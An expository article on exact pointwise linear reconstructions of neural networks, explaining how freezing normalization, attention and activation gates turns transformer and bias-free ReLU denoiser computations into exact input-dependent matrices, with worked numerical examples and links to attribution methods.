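# Exact local linear reconstructions of transformer forward passes by freezing nonlinear gates

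## The nonlinear parts of a transformer and what it means to freeze them

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the last vector to predict the next token. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, but a few steps are nonlinear, so we can't study the network by just multiplying its matrices together and examining the product.

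Exact local linear reconstruction replaces a transformer's nonlinear steps with linear ones, one input at a time. Each nonlinear step amounts to multiplying a signal by a factor that depends on the input, so an analyst can run the network once, record the factors, and hold them constant. The result is a frozen map, a set of ordinary matrices that, applied to the same input, return the network's output to within rounding error. The idea comes from image-denoising networks, and Golden (2025) applied it to open-weight language models in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*.

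### Linear, affine, homogeneous

A function $f$ is linear if $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$ and $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for any number $c$. Multiplication by 3 is linear. For example, it sends 2 to 6 and 5 to 15, and it sends $2+5=7$ to $6+15=21$. For vectors, the linear functions are exactly those that can be written as multiplication by a fixed matrix.

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. The function $3x+1$ is affine but not linear, because doubling the input from 2 to 4 changes the output from 7 to 13 rather than doubling it to 14. In neural networks the constant is called a bias, and a network with no biases in any layer is bias-free.

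Homogeneity of degree one is a weaker property than linearity. It requires only that scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. The absolute value has this property but is not linear, since 3 and −3 add up to 0 while their absolute values add up to 6. An affine function with a nonzero bias is not homogeneous, because the bias does not scale with the input. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) gives a practical consequence. If someone rescales a model's internal vectors, a readout that consists of a matrix alone still works, but a readout with a bias needs refitting.

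### One token through a decoder block

Most current language models are decoders, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", one of Golden's examples, a lookup table maps the last token to its embedding, a vector of 3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which the layers add their outputs. The stream then passes through a few dozen blocks with the same structure.

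A block begins with normalization. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square, so (1, 7), whose root mean square is 5, becomes (0.2, 1.4). Doubling the input to (2, 14) also doubles the root mean square, so the output is still (0.2, 1.4), whereas a linear function would have doubled its output. The older variant, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean before dividing. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study that freezes parts of an image-generating transformer, points out that subtracting the mean is linear, so the division is the only nonlinear step there too. Each coordinate is then multiplied by a learned scale, which is also linear. In most current decoders, according to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), normalization acts inside the branch that leads into each layer and leaves the residual stream itself unnormalized.

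The normalized vector goes into attention, which has several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position so far, and softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, called the attention weights. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. *Sightline* (2026) describes the same steps and concludes that only attention moves information between positions, since normalization and the later MLP treat each position separately.

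The matrices in a head are linear, and so is the weighted sum once the weights are fixed. For the purpose of freezing, the whole calculation of those weights counts as nonlinear, including the query-key product. The query and key both come from the same input, so doubling the vectors that enter the head quadruples every score before the softmax. *Tracr* (2023) counts only the softmax as nonlinear, because the query-key product is bilinear, meaning linear in the query and linear in the key when the other is held fixed.

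The block adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream, which is a linear step, and normalizes the result again with a new denominator. Then comes the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In its gated form two matrices, $W$ and $Z$, each multiply the vector. One product passes through an activation function such as SiLU, which multiplies a number $z$ by $\text{sigmoid}(z)$, a value between 0 and 1. The two branches then meet in a coordinate-by-coordinate product, and a third matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream:

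$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,[\,\text{SiLU}(Wx)\odot Zx\,].$$

This is not linear because SiLU is nonlinear and the product multiplies two functions of $x$ together. The block ends with a second addition to the residual stream, which, like the first, is linear.

The residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of what the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, starts from this description. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The only nonlinear parts of the model are the normalization denominators, the attention weights and the activation gates.

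### Each nonlinear step as a matrix times its input

Golden's method rests on the identity

$$f(x) = A(x)\,x,$$

in which $A(x)$ is a matrix whose entries depend on the input. For RMSNorm, $A(x)$ is a diagonal matrix holding the learned scales divided by the root mean square. With scales of 1, the vector (1, 7) gets a diagonal of 0.2s. For the gated MLP, $A(x)$ is $W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}(\text{SiLU}(Wx))\,Z$, where "diag" places the gate values along a diagonal. For an attention head, the part of the output that position $t$ takes from position $i$ is the attention weight $a_{ti}$, a single number, times a fixed product of the value and output matrices.

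Freezing means choosing one input $x^*$, computing $A(x^*)$, and then holding that matrix constant. The result is exact at $x^*$, with no remainder term, because $A(x^*)\,x^*$ is the product that the network computed.

A one-token prompt shows how the pieces combine. With a single position, each head has only one place to attend to and its weight is 1. Write $N_1$ and $N_2$ for the two frozen normalizations, $O$ for the summed matrices of the heads, and $M$ for the frozen MLP. The block's output is

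$$y^* = (I + M N_2)(I + O N_1)\,x^* = (I + O N_1 + M N_2 + M N_2 O N_1)\,x^*.$$

Each of the four terms is a route through the block: straight down the stream, through attention alone, through the MLP alone, or through attention and then the MLP. Further blocks multiply in further factors of the same form. With a longer prompt, attention also carries vectors across positions, and the end result is one matrix for each input token,

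$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*.$$

The matrix $J_i^+$ multiplies only the embedding of token $i$, but its entries depend on the entire prompt because every frozen factor does. Golden calls the set of these matrices, one per token, the detached Jacobian.

The identity holds only for layers without biases, because an added constant cannot be written as a matrix times the input. Many open-weight models have no biases in their linear layers. If a model does have them, the standard solution is to give the vector an extra coordinate that always equals one and store the constants in the matrix column that multiplies it. The constants then appear in the linear map as the contribution of that extra coordinate.

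How far from $x^*$ a frozen map remains correct depends on the nonlinearity. The activation function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its factor is 1 for every positive input. Such a function is piecewise linear, meaning that one matrix holds throughout a region of inputs. SiLU's factor is 0.881 at $x=2$ and already different at 2.5. Frozen transformers are pointwise linear, meaning that the map reproduces the output at one input and need not hold at any other. The title of an earlier version of Golden's paper called language models "locally linear", which a mathematician would take to mean linear throughout some neighbourhood. The later version uses "pointwise", which is more accurate.

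### Tangents and fitted matrices

Two other uses of matrices in interpretability sound much like this one, and they support quite different conclusions.

One of them relies on the ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (2, 3), it is the row (3, 2), because a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by about three times as much and a small increase in $x_2$ by about twice as much. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) approximates a vision-language model's output for a new image as the output for the old image plus the Jacobian times the difference between the two images, with an error that becomes negligible as the difference shrinks. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used the same construction to approximate the step from a subject such as Miles Davis to the answer "trumpet"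 by an affine function. Because the Jacobian describes changes, multiplying it by the input itself need not give the output. In the small example, this gives $3\cdot2+2\cdot3=12$, but the function's value is 6.

The other related object is a single matrix that approximates a layer across many inputs. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026), for instance, fits one by least squares to an MLP's recorded inputs and outputs. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) argue that the step from one layer to the next is close to linear in this sense. That is an empirical claim about typical behaviour, whereas the frozen map's exactness at $x^*$ follows from the algebra.

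SiLU is simple enough to compare all three numerically. Below, the frozen factor and the tangent line both come from the input 2, and the fitted multiplier comes from least squares over the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

| | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU itself | 0.731 | 1.762 | 2.858 |
| Frozen factor, $0.881\,x$ | 0.881 | 1.762 | 2.642 |
| Tangent line, $1.762+1.091\,(x-2)$ | 0.671 | 1.762 | 2.852 |
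| Fitted multiplier, $0.916\,x$ | 0.916 | 1.832 | 2.749 |

The frozen factor and the tangent line are both exact at 2, while the fitted multiplier is not exact anywhere. Away from 2, the tangent does better than the frozen factor in both columns because it includes how the gate changes with the input, which freezing deliberately leaves out. But the tangent is affine, and its constant term prevents the whole output from being divided among the inputs.

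*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that averages ordinary Jacobians from a thousand prompts into one matrix per layer. The lens does not try to reproduce a particular output exactly. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that each Jacobian is valid only close to its own input and that the average need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians.

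### Why an exact linear form is attractive

The output of a linear map is exactly the sum of its contributions, one per input token or one per route through the layers. Treating the network as a linear map also lets us apply the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a set of perpendicular input directions, a matching set of perpendicular output directions, and a strength (the singular value) for each pair. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) turns the direction (0, 1) into (1, 0) with strength 3, and (1, 0) into (0, 1) with strength 1. If a large matrix has only a few big singular values, then a few pairs of directions account for nearly all of what it does.

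Interpretability researchers already knew that freezing could be useful. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took small attention-only transformers, held the attention weights fixed, and expanded each model into a sum of linear paths from input token to output score. They set normalization aside, and they named the lack of MLPs as a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) proposed changing the architecture to use MLP layers that are easier to expand mathematically. Freezing leaves the trained model unchanged, but it requires a new set of matrices for every prompt. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), which Golden co-wrote, describes this as trading a very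 hard mathematical problem for a demanding data problem, because the analyst has to interpret a large collection of linear networks instead of one nonlinear network.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, posted on LessWrong, distinguishes methods that find a model's internal variables from methods that find how the model computes them, and places the Jacobian lens in the first group. In a comment on the post, the detached Jacobian's developer replies that an exact input-dependent map can capture how the model computes a representation, at least for a particular input.

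Different choices of what to freeze can produce different maps that are all exact. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), holding $x_1$ at 2 gives the row (0, 2), while holding $x_2$ at 3 gives (3, 0). Both return exactly 6, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them, but the whole output comes from $x_2$ in the first map and from $x_1$ in the second. A gated MLP consists of thousands of such products. Exactness alone therefore doesn't show how much the matrices reveal about the network and how much they merely reflect the analyst's choice of what to hold constant.

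## Bias-free ReLU networks, where the exact map is the ordinary Jacobian

A network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU has just one natural factor to freeze. If the network also has no biases, the frozen map equals the ordinary Jacobian, so the same matrix reproduces the output and gives the response to a small change in the input. Researchers first studied exact linear maps in networks of this kind, many of them image denoisers.

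### Masks, scaling and Euler's identity

Since ReLU's factor is always 1 or 0, on a vector it acts as a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, called a mask. A bias-free network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ therefore computes

$$f(y) = W_L R_{L-1} W_{L-1}\cdots R_1 W_1\,y = A_y\,y,$$

where $R_l$ is the mask at layer $l$. The matrix $A_y$ depends on $y$ only through the masks. A small enough change in $y$ flips no signs, so the masks stay the same and the network multiplies the changed input by the same matrix. This means $A_y$ is also the matrix of partial derivatives, and $f(y)=J(y)\,y$. The derivative doesn't exist if some unit receives exactly zero, but that unit outputs zero whichever mask value we choose, so the reconstruction is still exact.

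Take a network with two hidden units,

$$f(y_1,y_2) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(y_1+y_2) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(y_1-y_2).$$

At (1, 3) the units receive 4 and −2, so only the first is active and the output is 8. The matrix is the row $2\cdot(1,1)=(2,2)$, which gives $2\cdot1+2\cdot3=8$. At (3, 1) both units are active and the output is 14. The row becomes $2\cdot(1,1)+3\cdot(1,-1)=(5,-1)$, which gives $5\cdot3-1\cdot1=14$. Using the row (2, 2) at (3, 1) would give 8 instead of 14, because the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the line $y_1=y_2$, where the second unit switches on.

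Doubling (1, 3) to (2, 6) doubles the units' inputs to 8 and −4. Their signs don't change, so the row is still (2, 2) and the output doubles to 16. In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) prove as a lemma that every bias-free ReLU network is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that $f(\alpha y)=\alpha f(y)$ for every $\alpha\ge 0$. The lemma also covers networks with skip connections, since adding or concatenating vectors is linear. Homogeneity implies that a matrix that is exact at $y$ is exact along the whole ray from the origin through $y$.

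Homogeneity gives a second proof that the Jacobian is exact. Differentiating both sides of $f(\alpha y)=\alpha f(y)$ with respect to $\alpha$ gives $J(\alpha y)\,y=f(y)$, and setting $\alpha=1$ gives Euler's identity, $J(y)\,y=f(y)$. This proof does not depend on masks, so it also covers functions that are homogeneous of degree one but not piecewise linear, such as the length of a vector, $\sqrt{y_1^2+y_2^2}$. At (3, 4) the gradient of the length is (0.6, 0.8), and $0.6\cdot3+0.8\cdot4=5$, which is the length. Homogeneity makes the Jacobian exact at the point where it is computed, and ReLU's masks also keep the same matrix exact at nearby points.

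For a function of degree $k$, the same argument gives $J(y)\,y=k\,f(y)$. The product $x_1x_2$ has degree two, which is why multiplying its Jacobian at (2, 3) by the input gave 12 rather than 6. RMSNorm has degree zero if we ignore the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator, so its ordinary Jacobian times its input is zero. Transformers contain both kinds of operation, which is partly why multiplying a transformer's ordinary Jacobian by its input doesn't reproduce its output.

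### The net bias

With biases, a ReLU network is affine wherever the masks are constant:

$$f(y)=A_y\,y+b_y.$$

Mohan and colleagues call $b_y$ the net bias. It is the total contribution of the network's additive constants to the output, after they pass through the active units and the later weights. In a network with one hidden layer, $b_y=W_2R_1b_1+b_2$. The net bias changes with the input because the masks do, even though the individual biases are fixed.

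Suppose the second unit in the example receives $y_1-y_2+3$. At (1, 3) this equals 1, so both units are active and the output is 11. The matrix (5, −1) contributes 2 and the net bias contributes 9, so the Jacobian times the input no longer equals the output. Doubling the input to (2, 6) gives the second unit −1, which switches it off and reduces the net bias to zero. The output is then 16 instead of 22, so the network is no longer homogeneous.

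*Learning to reconstruct from saturated data*, a 2026 paper on repairing clipped audio and overexposed images, gives an example of a network that learned to reconstruct a signal through its biases and then failed on the same signal at a tenth of the amplitude. Removing the biases improved the result.

### From measuring complexity to removing noise

Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix*, constructed the exact matrix of a ReLU network for each input by setting the weight rows of inactive units to zero and multiplying the resulting matrices. They noted that this product equals the ordinary Jacobian, including in networks with convolution, average pooling and max pooling, and that it is constant in a small region around the input. A network with $H$ hidden units can produce at most $2^H$ different matrices. For smooth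 activations such as sigmoid and tanh, they described the gradients only as linear approximations.

Wang and colleagues wanted to measure how complicated a network's function is. For each output, they computed the corresponding row of the matrix for up to 10,000 inputs and stacked those rows into one large matrix. In a purely linear network all the rows would be identical, so the stack would have only one nonzero singular value. The more the rows vary, the more the singular values spread out, and they summarized this spread in a score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, going from one layer to four raised the score from 5.99 to 21.40 and accuracy from 53.9% to 56.3%. A convolutional network scored 59.65 and was 73.8% accurate. But averaging three of the networks gave an accuracy of 57.6%, better than any of the three, with a score of only 8.75, so the score is closer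 to a measure of complexity than of quality.

Arcadia Science's account, which traces exact linear mappings from this paper through image networks to language models, makes the history sound more direct than it was. Mohan and colleagues don't cite Wang and colleagues, and they arrived at the same matrix while investigating why denoisers fail at unfamiliar noise levels.

### Removing biases to handle unfamiliar noise

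In the standard denoising problem, a network must estimate a clean image $x$ from $y=x+n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $n$, measured here on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A blind denoiser does not receive $\sigma$ as an input.

Mohan and colleagues compared four convolutional architectures with and without additive constants. One was DnCNN, a widely used denoiser with 20 convolutional layers. The others were a recurrent network, a U-Net (which processes the image at several resolutions) and a simplified DenseNet (which has many skip connections). They trained the networks on 400 natural photographs and tested them on 68 others. They trained each network on a limited range of noise levels, then tested it on levels inside and outside that range.

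Both versions of each architecture did well at noise levels inside the training range. Outside it, the networks with biases deteriorated sharply, while the bias-free ones kept working. In one example, both versions of DnCNN trained on noise levels from 0 to 10 and then received an image with a noise level of 90. The biased version did badly, but the bias-free version matched the best denoisers of the time.

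When training covered noise levels from 0 to 100, the net bias of the biased networks stayed small throughout. When training stopped at 30 or 55, the net bias was small up to that level and then grew sharply, and the networks removed much less noise than the images contained at the levels where it grew. This is only a correlation. The paired design is stronger evidence, because the two versions of each architecture differ only in the additive constants. Mohan and colleagues conclude that biases prevent generalization, but say their observations don't fully explain why the bias-free networks generalize so well.

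Homogeneity partly explains why bias-free networks generalize to new noise levels. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance*, point out that for a homogeneous network, denoising $X+\lambda N$ is the same as denoising $X/\lambda+N$ and multiplying the result by $\lambda$. For example, an image with noise of 90 is nine times a fainter image with noise of 10. The bias-free network therefore has to remove an amount of noise it saw in training from an image fainter than those it was trained on. The algebra doesn't guarantee that it will handle faint images well, so the experiments were still necessary. The argument also suggests a limit, because rescaling pixel values doesn't change the amount of blur. When Mohan and colleagues added blur to the task, bias-free networks generalized to new noise levels at a fixed blur but did no better than biased ones at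 new blur levels.

Zhang and Guo also compared a plain U-Net made of convolutions and ReLUs with eight more elaborate denoisers that are not homogeneous. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in decibels where higher is better. On the familiar Gaussian noise, the plain network scored 32.85 and the best competitor, Xformer, scored 32.99. On an unfamiliar mixture of two other kinds of noise, the plain network scored highest at 21.67, the runner-up scored 21.19, and Xformer scored 17.89. These networks differ in many ways besides homogeneity, so this comparison is weaker evidence about biases than the matched pairs.

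### What the matrices of a denoiser contain

Since $f(y)=A_y\,y$, each pixel of the denoised image is a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, and the weights are one row of $A_y$. Mohan and colleagues displayed these rows as images. The weights in a row add up to one (some are negative), so each row computes a local average. This average covers a broad patch in uniform regions, but near an edge it covers only pixels on the same side, which avoids blurring the edge. The patches grow as the noise increases. The classical Wiener filter also averages more widely as noise increases, but it uses the same shape of patch everywhere in the image.

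For an image of 40 × 40 pixels, the singular value decomposition of $A_y$ has 1,600 singular values. In ten natural images with noise of 50, most of these values were close to zero, and the rest had nearly the same input and output directions. The network therefore approximately projects the noisy image onto a small set of directions, keeping the parts of the image along them and removing the rest. When displayed as pictures, the preserved directions contain features of the image, while the removed ones look like unstructured noise.

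Mohan and colleagues define the effective dimensionality of the matrix as the sum of its squared singular values,

$$d=\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

A perfect projection onto 50 directions has 50 singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so $d=50$. Its stable rank, which is $d$ divided by the largest squared singular value, is also 50. If we multiply random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel by the matrix, the total variance of the result is $\sigma^2 d$.

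Three measurements of these directions fit together:

- The effective dimensionality falls roughly as $1/\sigma$. With more noise, the network keeps fewer directions.
- The directions it keeps contain almost all of the clean image, at every noise level from 10 to 100.
- The sets of directions are nested. More than 95% of what the network keeps at a high noise level lies within what it keeps at a low one.

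These facts predict how the error grows. If the clean image passes through almost unchanged, then $A_y x\approx x$ and the remaining error is the noise that gets through:

$$\text{MSE}\approx \mathbb{E}\,\|A_y n\|^2\approx\sigma^2 d\approx\sigma^2\cdot\frac{c}{\sigma}=c\,\sigma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Doubling the noise level quadruples $\sigma^2$ but halves $d$, so the error only doubles. A projection onto a fixed set of directions would have four times the error. In decibels, making the input 10 worse should make the output only 5 worse, and this matches the measured curves, including those of networks that trained only on noise from 0 to 10. The derivation does treat $A_y$ as fixed while averaging over the noise, although $A_y$ depends on $y$ and $y$ contains the noise. Its agreement with the measured error is therefore a useful check on the approximation.

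### Diffusion denoisers

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and applying a denoiser many times. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, used bias-free denoisers to study whether such models learn the general distribution of images or memorize their training sets. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on sets of 1 to 100,000 face images, each 80 × 80 pixels.

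The network memorized its training image when it had only one, but with 100,000, its error on new faces matched its error on the training faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues then trained pairs of networks on sets with no images in common. When each set had 100,000 images, the two networks generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise, and those faces didn't resemble images in either training set. In one example, however, the two networks generated different faces.

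To find out what the networks had learned, they decomposed the Jacobian. If it is symmetric, with eigenvectors $e_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, then

$$f(y)=J(y)\,y=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\langle y,e_k\rangle\,e_k .$$

The network measures how much of each pattern $e_k$ is in the noisy image and keeps a fraction $\lambda_k$ of it. For faces, the patterns were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled the smooth areas between them. The network suppressed the finer waves more. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

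Theory provides a standard to compare the matrix with. The denoiser with the smallest possible mean squared error outputs the average of all clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability. Its Jacobian is

$$\nabla f^\star(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\text{Cov}[x\mid y],$$

the covariance of those possible clean images divided by the noise variance. A covariance matrix is always symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The near-symmetry that Mohan and colleagues measured is therefore what we should expect from a denoiser close to the optimum.

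To test more than symmetry, the researchers trained networks on artificial images whose best patterns they knew. One set had smooth regions separated by smooth contours, for which waves that follow the contours are nearly optimal. On these images, the networks improved at close to the best possible rate as noise fell. Another set contained disks that varied only in position (two coordinates), size, and foreground and background brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser should keep only the five directions that match these changes. The network's first five directions matched them closely, but it also kept extra waves in the background and along the edge of the disk. The number of extra directions grew as the noise fell, and performance fell short of the optimum. In a third test, the researchers applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every face. An ideal denoiser would do equally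 well on the rearranged faces, but the network did much worse. These results are good evidence that the preference for waves comes from the network and not only from the images. They also show that researchers can use the matrix to find a specific inefficiency in a trained network.

The preference doesn't extend to all architectures. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, found similar waves in a standard U-Net trained on 100,000 images, but only sparse, irregular patterns in a diffusion transformer, whether it was trained on 10 images or 100,000. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports the same difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Because a transformer's ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce its output, the transformer patterns describe only the model's sensitivity to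 small changes in its input.

These denoisers also have to infer the noise level from $y$. A homogeneous network can't estimate it from the overall size of $y$, because rescaling $y$ leaves the matrix unchanged. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a blind denoiser can still generate correct samples if the clean data have few degrees of freedom compared with the number of pixels. In a synthetic test with two-dimensional data, generation failed when the surrounding space also had two dimensions and succeeded when it had 500.

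### Exactness and symmetry are separate properties

A bias-free denoiser's Jacobian need not be both exact and nearly symmetric. Two recent networks each have only one of these properties.

Markou (2026) built a network of 0.82 million parameters in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* and tested its homogeneity. Scaling the input by powers of two scaled the output with exactly zero error, and other factors gave errors below 0.0001. A single LayerNorm would raise the error to about 0.9, because it removes the scale of its input. The network was trained on noise levels up to about 64 and still improved images at 200, from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels. This agrees with the earlier results but adds little evidence about their cause, since Markou tested only one trained network and did not compare it with a matching network with biases. Clipping noisy pixels to the valid range also made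 the task easier, by 2.23 decibels at a noise level of 50 on one test set.

The same network's Jacobian is far from symmetric. Markou divided the size of $J-J^\top$, which is zero for a symmetric matrix, by the size of $J$ and got 0.93. *Regularization by Denoising*, a 2018 study of older denoisers, reported the square of this ratio. DnCNN scored 0.0172, or about 0.13 before squaring, and BM3D, a denoiser that is not a neural network, scored 1.22. Even a score as low as DnCNN's is open to interpretation, since *Net2Net* (2025) classes DnCNN among the denoisers with non-symmetric Jacobians. Mohan and colleagues used a more lenient test, comparing only the singular vectors with non-negligible singular values. The reconstruction is exact for any homogeneous network, whether or not its Jacobian is symmetric. But asymmetry undermines the description of the network as a projection, because the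 input directions it responds to then differ from the directions it produces in the output.

In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) built a denoiser from the gradient of a scalar function, which makes its Jacobian exactly symmetric. They removed the biases and cited the identity $f(y)=J(y)\,y$. But their network uses GELU, a smooth activation, and group normalization, which divides by a quantity computed from the input. Neither is homogeneous of degree one, so the identity doesn't follow from removing the biases. In one of their examples, the three largest eigenvalues were 2.71, 2.16 and 2.03, whereas a projection has none above 1. The network therefore amplifies some patterns in the image as well as suppressing others.

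### Why denoisers are a favourable case

A denoiser's input and output are images of the same size, so we can display a row or a singular vector of its matrix as a picture and compare it with the photograph. Symmetry also makes sense only when the input and output spaces are the same, as they are here. If the matrix is close to symmetric, one set of pictures describes both the input patterns the network responds to and the output patterns it produces. In a language model, the matrix for a token maps an embedding to a vector many layers later, and we can't view either as a picture.

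Denoising also has a known optimum. The covariance formula gives the optimal matrix for a given distribution of images, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues could identify the extra directions in the disk experiment as a flaw.

The most important advantage is that each matrix holds throughout a region of inputs, so it correctly predicts the effect of any change that stays inside the region. Arcadia Science uses this kind of network for genetic data. But the regions may be very small. A layer with 64 channels on a 40 × 40 image has 102,400 ReLUs, and the matrix can change when any one of them switches. Mohan and colleagues warn that their interpretations are "very local" for this reason, and they leave the network's global behaviour as an open problem. A frozen transformer is only pointwise linear and has no such region, so the matrix that reproduces its output differs from the one that predicts the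 effect of small changes.

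## Freezing activation gates in the MLP

Current language models mostly use SiLU or GELU in their MLPs instead of ReLU. For these smooth activations, the factor that multiplies the input to give the output differs from the derivative, and freezing the gate replaces the derivative with that factor. This fully determines the linear map for an MLP with one branch. A gated MLP multiplies two branches together, so the analyst also has to choose which branch to hold constant, and this choice changes which inputs the output is attributed to.

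### The line from the origin and the tangent

SiLU and GELU both multiply a number by a gate:

$$\text{SiLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x),\qquad \text{GELU}(x)=x\cdot\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$. Both gates rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, approximates $\Phi$ with a formula based on tanh. Anyone copying that formula from Golden's appendix should change the constant from 0.44715 to the standard 0.044715. The misprinted value would give a gate of 0.910 at $x=1$, where the correct one is 0.841.

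Write either function as $f(x)=g(x)\,x$. Freezing the gate at $x^*$ gives the function $g(x^*)\,x$, whose graph is the straight line from the origin through the point $(x^*, f(x^*))$. Its slope is $f(x^*)/x^*$. The derivative has a second term, from the product rule:

$$f'(x)=g(x)+x\,g'(x).$$

Freezing drops the second term. For SiLU at an input of 2, this term is 0.210, the difference between the derivative (1.091) and the frozen slope (0.881). Multiplying the frozen slope by the input gives the correct output, 1.762. Using the derivative instead gives 2.182, which is 0.420 too high because the tangent line crosses the vertical axis at −0.420 rather than at zero.

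For SiLU, the frozen slope and the derivative differ by at most 0.224, a gap they reach near ±1.54. They can still have opposite signs. At −2 the frozen slope is 0.119 but the derivative is −0.091, because SiLU decreases until it reaches its minimum of −0.278 near −1.28. Golden calls SiLU an adaptive homogeneous function. It is homogeneous of degree one once we freeze the gate, but not before, since SiLU(4) is 3.928 and twice SiLU(2) is 3.523.

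The graph of ReLU consists of two straight rays that meet at the origin, so the tangent at any other point is also the line from the origin through that point. The same is true of leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. For example, it turns −3 into −0.03, where the tangent and the line from the origin both have slope 0.01.

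No curved activation has this property. The derivative of $f(x)/x$ is

$$\frac{x f'(x)-f(x)}{x^2},$$

which is zero exactly where the two slopes agree. If they agree throughout an interval, then $f(x)/x$ is constant there and the graph is a straight line through the origin.

### The same slope in attribution methods

Researchers used the slope $f(x)/x$ well before Golden applied it to language models. It appears in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. LRP passes the value of one output backwards through the network, and each unit splits what it receives among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed.

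Suppose unit $j$ receives $z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}x_i$ and outputs $f(z_j)$. If $r_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, the rule is

$$r_i=\sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,r_j .$$

Now write each relevance as the unit's activation times a multiplier, so that $r_j=m_j f(z_j)$ and $r_i=m_i x_i$. Substituting these and dividing by $x_i$ gives

$$m_i=\sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,m_j .$$

This is the chain rule with $f(z)/z$ in place of the derivative. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proved this equivalence. For example, $3\,\text{SiLU}(x_1+x_2)$ equals 5.285 at (0.5, 1.5). LRP gives a quarter of this (1.321) to $x_1$ and three quarters (3.964) to $x_2$. The frozen map is the row (2.642, 2.642), and multiplying its entries by the inputs gives the same two numbers.

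Ancona and colleagues also showed how to compute LRP by replacing the gradient of each activation with its output divided by its input. A stop-gradient on the gate has the same effect for SiLU. For ReLU, the replacement changes nothing, so LRP reduces to the ordinary gradient times the input.

When $f(0)=0$, the frozen slope is also the average derivative between 0 and $z$, as Ancona and colleagues point out for ReLU and tanh. For example, SiLU's derivative is 0.5 at 0 and 1.091 at 2, and its average over that interval is 0.881. The frozen slope therefore measures the output relative to a baseline of zero. Ancona and colleagues distinguish this kind of attribution from local attribution, which describes the response to a tiny change. In their example, the forecast capital from two investments is $1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The second investment matters more locally because its coefficient is larger.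 But if someone puts 100 into the first and 5 into the second, the first accounts for 105 of the total and the second for 50.

If an activation function doesn't pass through the origin, its ratio of output to input grows without limit near zero. The sigmoid, for example, equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio is about 50 at $z=0.01$. Ancona and colleagues found that in image classifiers with sigmoid or softplus activations, LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels and produced nothing meaningful. They suggest that these large ratios are the cause. SiLU and GELU avoid the problem because their ratios are gates, which stay between 0 and 1.

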